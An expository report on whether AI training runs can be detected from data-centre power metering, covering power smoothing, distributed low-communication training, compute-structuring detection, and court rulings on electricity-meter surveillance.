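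Even the 0.7-megawatt swing might be detectable. Kimpson and colleagues assumed random meter noise of about 0.5% of the average reading. At that level, if the cadence is steady, the remaining cycle would have roughly 20 times the noise's power at the same frequency in a 16-second frame. However, variation from cooling equipment or unsmoothed racks could easily hide this signal.

The simulations by Kimpson and colleagues also suggest that partial smoothing may not be enough to hide training. When equipment removed half of the power swing near the cadence, detection fell by at most 2 percentage points. Their line tracker detected every run in which the operator raised power during the low phase. But they didn't simulate storage that removes the cycle completely.

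Nobody seems to have run a training detector on measured power from a smoothed site. Choukse et al. and *EasyRider* tested only whether smoothing protects the grid. Their results show that an operator could greatly weaken the regular power swings that training produces, but they don't show how much smoothing would defeat a particular detector.

If smoothing does work as a disguise, it would add far less overhead than making the training steps irregular, which required 93 to 267% more computation in small tests. Dummy work adds about 12% to the electricity use in the example, and good storage adds less than 1%. The grid company might also require the operator to install the equipment, so a flat trace would not be evidence of an attempt to hide something.

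Smoothing would often leave evidence of training on longer timescales. An energy store sized for one-second cycles can't hide a long checkpoint, and even a larger one can't hide a run's total energy use over weeks. These signs are less specific to training than a steady power cycle, and an operator could run other jobs to fill the longer gaps.

### Metering behind or on the storage

A verifier can avoid the smoothing by placing a meter between the storage and the GPUs, where the full swing is still present. Kimpson and colleagues also suggest metering the store itself. If *G* is the power drawn from the grid, *L* the computing load and *S* the power going into the store, then

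*L* = *G* − *S*.

In the example, the grid meter shows a constant 89.5 megawatts. The store's meter alternates between −10.5 megawatts while discharging and +19.5 megawatts while charging, so it shows the load's 30-megawatt swing inverted. A verifier could detect the cadence from the store's meter alone, or combine the readings from both meters to reconstruct the load.

This works best for a verifier when one large battery serves the whole site, but Choukse and colleagues and *EasyRider* both favour storage in or near the racks. A site battery leaves the equipment inside the building exposed to power swings, and if it fails, the grid could be exposed to all of them too. A central battery also gains nothing from averaging across racks during a synchronised run, because their power rises and falls together.

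At 100 kilowatts per rack, a 100-megawatt site has about 1,000 racks, each of which might have its own energy store. The verifier might not need to meter them all. If a training run occupied 10% of the racks, a random sample of 44 racks would have a 99% chance of including at least one that the run was using. But an operator who knew which racks had meters could train on the others, so the verifier would have to move the meters without warning or install them on every rack.

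When capacitors inside a rack's power supplies smooth its power draw, a meter must be even closer to the chips to detect the workload's regular power swings. Choukse and colleagues propose that operators monitor power throughout the data centre and look for dangerous frequencies in real time. Such a system could record the swings before energy storage removes them, but the operator would control the records.

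Metering around the storage can't separate dummy work from real work, because the GPU combines the two loads before they reach a meter. The verifier would have to tell them apart from finer details of the current. Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe on a single GPU detected most runs that mixed training with decoy inference, which is somewhat encouraging, but nobody seems to have tested a probe on a GPU with power smoothing enabled.

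## Training spread across sites with little communication

Smoothing equipment hides a training run's rhythm but leaves its whole load at one site. A developer might instead divide the run among several sites, for example if no single site has enough electricity. The effect on the power traces depends on how often the sites have to wait for one another.

In ordinary synchronous training, the sites average their gradients at every step, just as the GPUs at a single site do. If *θ* stands for the parameters and *g*<sub>m</sub> for the gradient from site *m*, the simplest update for *M* sites is

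*θ*<sub>new</sub> = *θ* − *η* (*g*<sub>1</sub> + … + *g*<sub>M</sub>) / *M*,

where *η* sets the size of the step. No site can begin the next step until the average arrives. If a model has 100 billion parameters and each gradient value takes two bytes, a site must send about 200 gigabytes per step. This takes 4 seconds at 400 gigabits a second, a standard connection speed inside data centres, and more than four hours at 100 megabits a second.

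Sites with enough dedicated fibre can still train in sync. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites Sevilla and Troynikov (2025), who judged it feasible to join 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre into a 10-gigawatt system. Those sites would wait for one another at every step, so their power meters should all show the same rhythm.

### Local steps and an outer update

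Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reduced the traffic by letting sites work alone for long periods. DiLoCo stands for distributed low-communication training. Each of *k* sites starts a round with the same parameters, *θ*<sub>old</sub>, and takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own share of the data. The sites then have different parameters, *θ*<sub>1</sub> to *θ*<sub>k</sub>. They send the changes they have made, and the average change is

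Δ = [(*θ*<sub>old</sub> − *θ*<sub>1</sub>) + … + (*θ*<sub>old</sub> − *θ*<sub>k</sub>)] / *k*.

A second optimiser treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update *θ*<sub>old</sub>. Every site receives the result and begins another round.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites lower it to 0.90 and 0.94. The reductions are 0.10 and 0.06, so their average, Δ, is 0.08. Subtracting Δ from 1.00 gives 0.92, the plain average of the two sites' values. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which also carries forward part of the changes from earlier rounds. Douillard and colleagues found that this worked better than plain averaging.

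The main test trained a model with 150 million parameters on eight workers that exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for synchronous training, which used the same amount of data and computation but 500 times more communication. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Lengthening the interval between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The largest model tested had only 400 million parameters.

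### Variants that wait less

DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but the sites still send the whole model at once and pause training until they receive the result. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times while the sites continue training. This spreads out the traffic and can remove the pause, but the sites must still follow the same sequence of steps.

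*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, drops that requirement too. Each group of chips trains at its own speed and sends fragments to a central program. The program can update a fragment after receiving it from as few as one group, though it usually waits briefly for others. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. With eight groups, the method matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters.

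Google split training into decoupled groups mainly for reliability. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight decoupled groups spent 88% of the available chip time on useful steps. Ordinary training reached 58%, even with software that let it continue on fewer chips after a failure. An honest developer could therefore adopt the method to lose less time to failures.

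### The largest dispersed runs

In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a run with about seven times as many parameters. Anyone could contribute machines over ordinary internet links, and participants joined and left during the run, so it had no fixed set of sites or hardware. The finished model was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. Participants also compressed the changes they sent, which according to Rahman cut traffic by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality.

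According to Rahman, the model has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8×10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. In May 2026, Rahman called its training the largest published run based on DiLoCo. About 140 H100 GPUs could do that much computation in 100 days if each ran at 4×10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a plausible working speed. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from 2024, took 79 times as much computation, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 138 times as much. The newest models may have taken even more.

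How well the method would work at that scale is unclear from the published results. Averaging many separately trained copies can waste computation, because the copies drift apart. Rahman's simulator estimates that a 160-billion-parameter run would keep 60% of the value of its computation with seven sites and 37% with 34. The 60% estimate looks low compared with Google's results with eight groups, although Google's models were much smaller. Rahman fitted the simulator to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, so both estimates are extrapolations.

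### What the meters would show

Nobody seems to have published facility power readings from a DiLoCo run, so its power signature has to be inferred from how the method works.

Take a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the former US reporting threshold, that lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds). At the same speed per GPU, it needs

10<sup>26</sup> / (4×10<sup>14</sup> × 8.64×10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 29,000 GPUs.

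They draw 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, or about 40 megawatts in total. The table shows this run divided equally among different numbers of sites, assuming that dispersal wastes no computation and that power drops by 30% in each training step.

| Sites | GPUs per site | Load per site | Swing per site | Operations per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,000 | 40 MW | 12 MW | 10<sup>26</sup> |
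| 20 | 1,450 | 2 MW | 0.6 MW | 5×10<sup>24</sup> |
| 200 | 145 | 0.2 MW | 0.06 MW | 5×10<sup>23</sup> |

Spreading the training across sites doesn't reduce the total energy, which is about 97 gigawatt-hours in each case. If averaging the copies wasted half of the computation, the run would need twice the energy. But a 2-megawatt site draws only about as much power as 2,000 average US homes, and is far less conspicuous than a 40-megawatt site.

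GPUs at the same site would probably still exchange gradients at every step, so each site should keep its own cadence. The sites would no longer share a cadence, because nothing would keep their steps aligned. If a grid operator added up all 20 loads, the combined swing would typically be about 2.7 megawatts instead of 12, because the sum of independent fluctuations grows only with the square root of their number.

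A line tracker on one site's meter might still detect the local cadence if training accounts for most of the site's load. In a 100-megawatt data centre that mainly runs inference, a 2-megawatt share of the run would add a swing of only 0.6% of the site's load. Very small sites might also have shallower swings, as Kimpson and colleagues found with a single A100, but nobody seems to have measured how the swing grows with the number of GPUs.

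The original form of DiLoCo should add a second, much slower rhythm. With one-second steps and an exchange every 500 steps, each site would pause about every eight minutes. That rhythm is far too slow for a tracker that searches between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, but an ordinary meter might record it. Rahman reports that Covenant-72B spent 94.5% of its time computing. A run that computed for the same share of its time and exchanged changes as rarely as INTELLECT-1 would pause for about two minutes every 38 minutes, which one-minute readings could show. The pauses would also occur at every site at about the same time, which would be good evidence that the sites were working together.

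The newer variants would remove much of this evidence. Google tested Decoupled DiLoCo on two types of chip that ran at different speeds. When all eight groups had to wait for the slowest, they spent 84% of the available time on useful steps, and recordings of chip activity showed regular gaps. When they didn't have to wait, the figure rose to 100% and the gaps disappeared. The recordings did not measure power, but a power meter is unlikely to show pauses when chip activity has none.

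Having more sites also gives the verifier more chances to detect the run. If each of 20 metered sites had only a 20% chance of triggering an alarm, and the chances were independent, there would be a 99% chance of at least one alarm. But each site does only 5×10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below both the US threshold and the European Union's 10<sup>25</sup>. Proving that one site was used for training would not prove that the run was reportable, so the verifier would have to show that the sites were part of the same run.

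### Adding up the pieces

Ansari warns that large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if dispersed training continues to scale. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic about detecting runs in commercial clouds. "Compute structuring" means dividing a run into pieces to avoid regulation, much as money launderers divide a large payment. Seferis and Fist rely more on billing and monitoring records than on power data, and assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.

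In their scheme, each provider compares a customer's job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers. A job that exceeds all three thresholds is classed as training, and one that exceeds only one or two is classed as potential training. A second program then adds up the customer's flagged jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran in parallel and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total or its rate is too high, the customer faces an inspection.

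For a legal limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging individual jobs of 10<sup>24</sup> operations or more. All 20 pieces in the example would exceed this threshold, and the operator would need more than 100 pieces to keep each one below it. Heim and colleagues say that a single provider can easily see a run divided among its own data centres, but that several providers would have to share information to see one divided among them. They think a well-chosen threshold could force an operator to use more than ten providers.

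Rahman and Tajdari object that this defence fails if customers can disguise training from the provider. The objection is only partly right. Seferis and Fist point out that a disguise can add activity but can't reduce the computation that training needs, so a large job would still be flagged for its size. But large inference services would be flagged too. At the example's speed, 290 GPUs running for 100 days would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations whatever they were doing. Providers would need a reliable classifier to clear innocent customers, and it might also clear a well-disguised training run.

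The rule for parallel jobs also has a weakness, because it depends on noticing the traffic between them. Seferis and Fist argue that even 1,000 times less traffic than usual would be noticeable, since a training run normally sends almost nothing outside its data centre. They were writing about experiments with models of up to a billion parameters, and Covenant-72B has since shown that much heavier compression can work. If the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier exchanged data every 500 one-second steps with 150-fold compression, its traffic would average about 21 megabits a second. That would be 75,000 times less than in ordinary training, provided both savings held at that size. Rahman gives the average US household upload speed as 57 megabits a second, and thinks traffic monitoring would probably be ineffective.

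Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if the pieces of a training run exchanged almost no data. A regulator could instead add up all of a customer's large jobs, whether or not they communicate, but it would then have to inspect more companies whose jobs are unrelated to each other. Both versions need identity checks that can show when several accounts belong to the same developer. Neither covers an operator that owns its sites, and nobody has tested the scheme on real cloud records.

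Some checks stay just as strong when a training run is split into smaller pieces. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) considers chips that occasionally save a snapshot of their work, which inspectors later examine on a random sample of chips. It proves that an operator can't reduce the chance of detection by spreading a run over more chips for less time each. If each chip saves one snapshot every ten days, a run on 100 chips for ten days leaves evidence on about 100 chips. The same run on 1,000 chips for one day gives each chip a one-in-ten chance of saving a snapshot, so about 100 chips still hold evidence. Power metering offers no such guarantee, because a smaller site produces a smaller signal.

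The snapshots help only if inspectors can sample from all the operator's chips, which requires a reliable register of who owns the chips. Registration rules differ widely in which clusters they would cover. The former US order also required reports on computing clusters above 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. All 29,000 GPUs in the example would reach only about 3×10<sup>19</sup> at full speed, so the rule would not have covered them even if they were in one building. A proposed international agreement would register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, and each of the 20 sites has about 90 times that much computing power.

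Rahman's simulations suggest that a determined developer could exceed current training thresholds even with sites below that limit, but reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take thousands of sites and billions of dollars of hardware. Rahman therefore trusts chip registers, short-notice inspections, financial investigation and rewards for whistleblowers more than monitoring each site. Every additional site needs people to install and maintain the machines, and any of those people could report the site. Rahman expects rewards to work much less well against a state, because a foreign whistleblower programme can't easily reach its staff.

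## Court rulings on inferring activity from electricity use

Compulsory metering and inspection both need a legal basis. Courts have mostly considered electricity readings in cases where police were looking for cannabis in people's homes. None of the rulings below concerns a meter that checks what a data centre is computing, so applying them to data centres requires an argument by analogy.

In the United States, the main constitutional limit is the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. Judges first ask whether the government's action counts as a search. If it does, they ask whether it was reasonable, which in a criminal investigation usually means that the police had a warrant.

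### Heat from a house in Oregon

In 1991, a federal agent suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis in his home in Florence, Oregon. Indoor growers typically use powerful lamps, so agents pointed a thermal imager at the building from the street. The garage roof and one wall were hotter than the rest of the home and much warmer than the neighbouring homes. A judge issued a warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and electricity bills.

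In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that scanning a home with a thermal imager was a search under the Fourth Amendment. Under the majority's rule, the government searches a home when it uses a device that is not in general public use to learn details it could once have learned only by going inside. The imager showed only heat, not people or activities, so the agents had to infer that lamps were in use. The majority rejected the argument that this reliance on inference put the scan outside the amendment. This matters for power readings, which also reveal activities only by inference.

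The justices did not rule on the electricity bills. Bills and heat are both signs of heavy electricity use, as in the West Midlands raid, but they differ legally because the agents measured the heat themselves, while the electricity company already had the bills.

### Fifteen-minute readings in Naperville

The city of Naperville, Illinois, owns its electricity utility. With help from an $11 million federal grant, it replaced household meters that gave one total a month with smart meters that recorded consumption every 15 minutes. The city kept the readings for up to three years. Residents could ask for a meter without wireless transmission, but that meter collected the same data, and they couldn't buy electricity from anyone else. A residents' group sued, alleging that the readings revealed when people were home, when they slept and ate, and which appliances they used.

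The Seventh Circuit held in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) that collecting smart-meter readings was a search. It considered the data at least as revealing as the thermal images in *Kyllo*. An analyst could compare months of readings with the known pattern of grow lights and identify the lamps more confidently than the agents in *Kyllo* had. The court also found that smart meters were not in general public use, because only part of a specialised industry had adopted them.

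The lower court had dismissed the case before any trial, so the appeal judges had to accept the group's factual allegations as true and did not test how much 15-minute readings can reveal. The appliance-recognition experiments described earlier used readings taken every few seconds or more often. Readings every 15 minutes would hide many short uses of appliances, though they could still show when a house was busy or empty.

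The judges decided that the search was reasonable without a warrant. Utility staff, not police, collected and reviewed the readings, and nobody had to enter a home. Prosecution was also unlikely, since "using too much electricity is not yet a crime in Naperville", and city policy barred the utility from giving customer data to police without a warrant or court order. The judges weighed the intrusion on privacy against substantial public benefits, including faster repairs after power cuts, prices that encourage people to use less at peak times, and fewer visits to read meters.

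The judges warned that they might decide differently if a city took readings more often, or if police and other officials outside the utility could get them more easily. A meter for detecting AI training would raise both concerns. The line tracker needs at least two readings a second, 1,800 times as many as Naperville took, and their purpose would be to find violations.

### Records that a utility already holds

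Naperville had also argued that residents gave up their privacy in the readings by choosing to buy electricity. This argument relies on the third-party rule, which comes from the Supreme Court cases *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). The justices held that people could not expect privacy in their bank records or the telephone numbers they dialled, because they had voluntarily revealed them to a company. The government could therefore obtain the records from the company without carrying out a search.

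Another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, applied this reasoning to electricity in *United States v. Golden Valley Electric Association* (2012). Federal drug investigators had demanded the records of three homes from an Alaskan electricity cooperative through an administrative subpoena, which an agency can issue without a judge's approval. The cooperative objected, but the court enforced the subpoena, holding that the records were relevant to a drug investigation and that customers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in a company's ordinary business records. The court did not rule out that a company's promise of confidentiality could sometimes justify refusing a subpoena.

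The Naperville judges rejected the city's version of the argument. They reasoned that there was no third party, because the city's own utility collected the readings, and they doubted that people accept near-constant monitoring just by having electricity at home. The two rulings are compatible because the Alaska investigators asked for records that a company already had, while the Naperville residents objected to a public body collecting the data.

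The Supreme Court of Canada has also sided with police in two cannabis cases. In *R. v. Plant* (1993), police looked up a house's electricity use through a computer link to Calgary's utility and found that it was about four times that of comparable homes. The majority held that these totals did not reveal the "biographical core" of personal information that the Canadian constitution protects.

*R. v. Gomboc* (2010) is closer to workload identification, because police used the shape of a power trace. Without a warrant, they asked the utility to attach a recording ammeter to a Calgary house's supply, where it stayed for about five days. The current followed a cycle typical of cannabis growing. Seven of the nine justices ruled for the police, but only four because they thought the recording revealed too little about private life. The other three relied on an Alberta regulation that let utilities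 give customer information to police unless the customer had asked for confidentiality, which the suspect had not done. The case therefore only weakly supports the view that detailed power traces are never private.

### How phone-location cases changed the third-party rule

The US rule has weakened since Golden Valley. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained at least seven days of a suspect's phone-location records from wireless companies without a warrant. The Court reasoned that the records were far more revealing than bank records, and that the suspect had not really chosen to share them because it is hard to live without a phone.

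The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police used a warrant to obtain Google's location data for phones within 150 metres of the building. The government argued that obtaining two hours of location data was too minor an intrusion to count as a search, and that users had voluntarily turned on the feature that recorded it. A five-justice majority rejected both arguments, holding that the Fourth Amendment applies however short the period of data, and that people do not give up their privacy by using a phone in ordinary ways. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

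Neither case was about electricity, but their reasoning supports a householder's objection to police obtaining smart-meter data. Electricity is at least as hard to do without as a phone, and the readings concern the inside of a home, where constitutional protection is strongest. The amount of data can also be similar. The companies logged Carpenter's location about 101 times a day on average, and a meter that records every 15 minutes takes 96 readings a day.

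There are also good arguments against extending the phone cases to electricity meters. People carry their phones to the doctor, to political meetings and into other people's homes, but a meter covers one building. The majority in Chatrie also compared Google's location records to a personal journal that users consult and edit, and few people treat their meter readings that way. The justices distinguished Miller and Smith without overruling them. US investigators can therefore probably still obtain monthly electricity totals fairly easily, while detailed household readings are more likely than before to require a warrant.

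A sixth justice, Neil Gorsuch, agreed with the result in Chatrie but preferred a property-based approach, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). If more justices adopted that approach, it could matter whether a contract or statute gives customers rights over their meter data.

### Searching whole ZIP codes in Sacramento

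Statutes can protect electricity records even when a constitutional claim fails. EFF, a digital-rights group whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs, says that Sacramento's public electricity utility worked with police for more than a decade to search the smart-meter data of thousands of residents for signs of cannabis growing. Without first having a suspect, police repeatedly asked for information on customers in a whole ZIP code, using a form on which the utility had preprinted the words "ongoing investigation".

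In the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (8 January 2026), the judge found that the utility had broken a California law on the confidentiality of customer data by handing over names, addresses and electricity use in response to these requests. She ordered it to stop giving police ZIP-code lists unless there was a real ongoing investigation, but rejected the claim under the California constitution and all claims against the city and its police chief. She also held that one of the three parties suing, a non-profit organisation, had no standing, so only the two individuals won.

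In February 2026, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (2026) asked the court to disallow some of the legal costs that the winning side had claimed.

Like the Sacramento police, a regulator that scanned every data centre's power readings for signs of training would be searching before it had any suspects. The judgment would not necessarily prohibit this, because it was based on one state's law and the wording of the requests. But a statute that allows disclosure only for existing investigations would be a poor basis for continuous monitoring.

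### Meter readings as personal data in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, covers any information about an identified or identifiable person, whether or not collecting it counts as a search. In 2011, under an earlier law, the EU's data-protection authorities concluded that household smart-meter readings are normally personal data, because the utility can link them to a customer.

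A utility therefore needs a lawful basis for using the readings, such as carrying out its contract with the customer or meeting a legal duty. It must also limit how much data it collects and how long it keeps it. For example, if monthly totals are enough for billing, billing alone doesn't justify storing a reading every second. Separate rules govern how police handle personal data.

The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a data centre can't invoke it just because a power trace reveals something about its business. The law could still apply if readings from a server or chip revealed something about an identifiable user, as Heim and colleagues feared they might. Readings from a facility meter seem much less likely to do so.

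### Weaker protection for commercial premises

The Fourth Amendment also protects businesses. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court held that inspectors generally need a warrant to enter the private areas of commercial premises if the owner refuses entry. For a routine inspection, they can get a warrant without evidence against that particular business by showing that they chose the site under reasonable general standards, such as the time since its last inspection.

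Businesses have less protection than households against observation from outside the building. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency had not conducted a search when it hired a photographer to take aerial pictures of a plant after the company refused a second inspection. The majority in *Kyllo* distinguished this case partly because the plant was an industrial site, not a home. A thermal image of a data centre might therefore not be a search either, but the *Dow* majority suggested that more advanced equipment could require a warrant.

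The law may also depend on where the meter is. Readings from a utility's existing meter resemble the business records in Golden Valley, but installing a probe inside a data centre requires access to private property. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that attaching a GPS tracker to a suspect's car was a search because it involved physical trespass. By the same reasoning, a regulator that clamped a coil around a company's cable without permission would probably be conducting a search, even if the coil revealed little.

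Some closely regulated industries have even less protection. *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld warrantless inspections of vehicle dismantlers under a law that limited when and how inspectors could carry them out. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to treat hotels the same way, even though they need licences. It said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mineral mining and vehicle scrapyards. It also held that hotels were entitled to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand for their guest records before facing a penalty for refusing. Data centres currently seem more like hotels than like those four industries.

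Trade secrecy is a stronger argument for limiting who sees an operator's power trace than for preventing the government from collecting it. An operator could plausibly claim that very detailed readings are a trade secret, since Gao and colleagues used power data to reconstruct the layers of neural networks. But trade secret status doesn't automatically prevent the government from collecting information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe a company compensation for disclosing secret data that it had promised to keep confidential. The Court found no such right for data the company had submitted without that promise.

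### The US survey of cryptocurrency miners

A legal challenge in 2024 stopped a mandatory federal survey of cryptocurrency miners' electricity use, but it didn't settle any of these questions. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, had issued the survey under an emergency procedure that let it skip the usual public comment period. It argued that a rising bitcoin price and severe winter weather could strain the electricity grid.

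The Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, and Riot Platforms, a mining company, sued in federal court in Texas. They argued that there was no emergency, and that answering the survey would cost them money and expose confidential information. On 23 February, the judge temporarily blocked the survey after finding that the miners were likely to win their challenge to the emergency procedure. About a week later, the EIA agreed to abandon the survey, destroy the answers it had received and seek public comment before trying again.

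The case ended before any final ruling. The judge did not rule that miners had a constitutional right to keep their electricity use private, or that the agency lacked the power to ask about it. The main lesson for an agency planning a similar survey of AI data centres is to follow the ordinary procedure.

### What could authorise a data-centre meter

A statute would be the clearest legal basis for requiring sites to report their readings. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand reports from companies if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. A legislature could meet these conditions by defining which sites must report, how often they must take readings and what the regulator may use the readings for.

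Existing reporting laws serve purposes other than identifying workloads. The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use every year, with protection for trade secrets. Mirza (2026) reports in *What’s next for California’s climate laws following an appeals court split decision* that the Ninth Circuit halted parts of California's climate disclosure rules but let the part covering companies' direct emissions and those from the energy they buy go ahead. Annual totals like these can't show what a computer was doing, so identifying workloads would require a much more intrusive law.

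A government could also make metering a condition of a licence, or a grid company could include it in a connection agreement. NERC's 2026 alert already asks grid companies to put data requirements in their connection conditions, but its purpose is grid reliability. Passing those readings to an AI regulator would change their purpose, and the Naperville judges put considerable weight on keeping readings away from law enforcement. The outcome in Patel suggests requiring a licence would not, by itself, allow inspections without a warrant.

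Consent avoids many of these problems. The Naperville judges thought the city could have avoided the dispute by giving residents a genuine choice about smart meters. A cloud provider can put monitoring terms in its contracts, and a data-centre operator can agree to a verifier's meter in return for some benefit. Consent works best for operators that want to prove their compliance, because an operator with something to hide can refuse.

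Checks between rival states would probably be based on a treaty, but in the United States a treaty can't override constitutional rights, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors visit private chemical plants, and the US law that implements it deals with this limit by requiring officials to ask for the owner's consent and, if the owner refuses, to seek a warrant. An AI treaty could use the same procedure for meters inside data centres, with judges approving routine monitoring under published criteria instead of requiring evidence that a particular operator had broken the rules.
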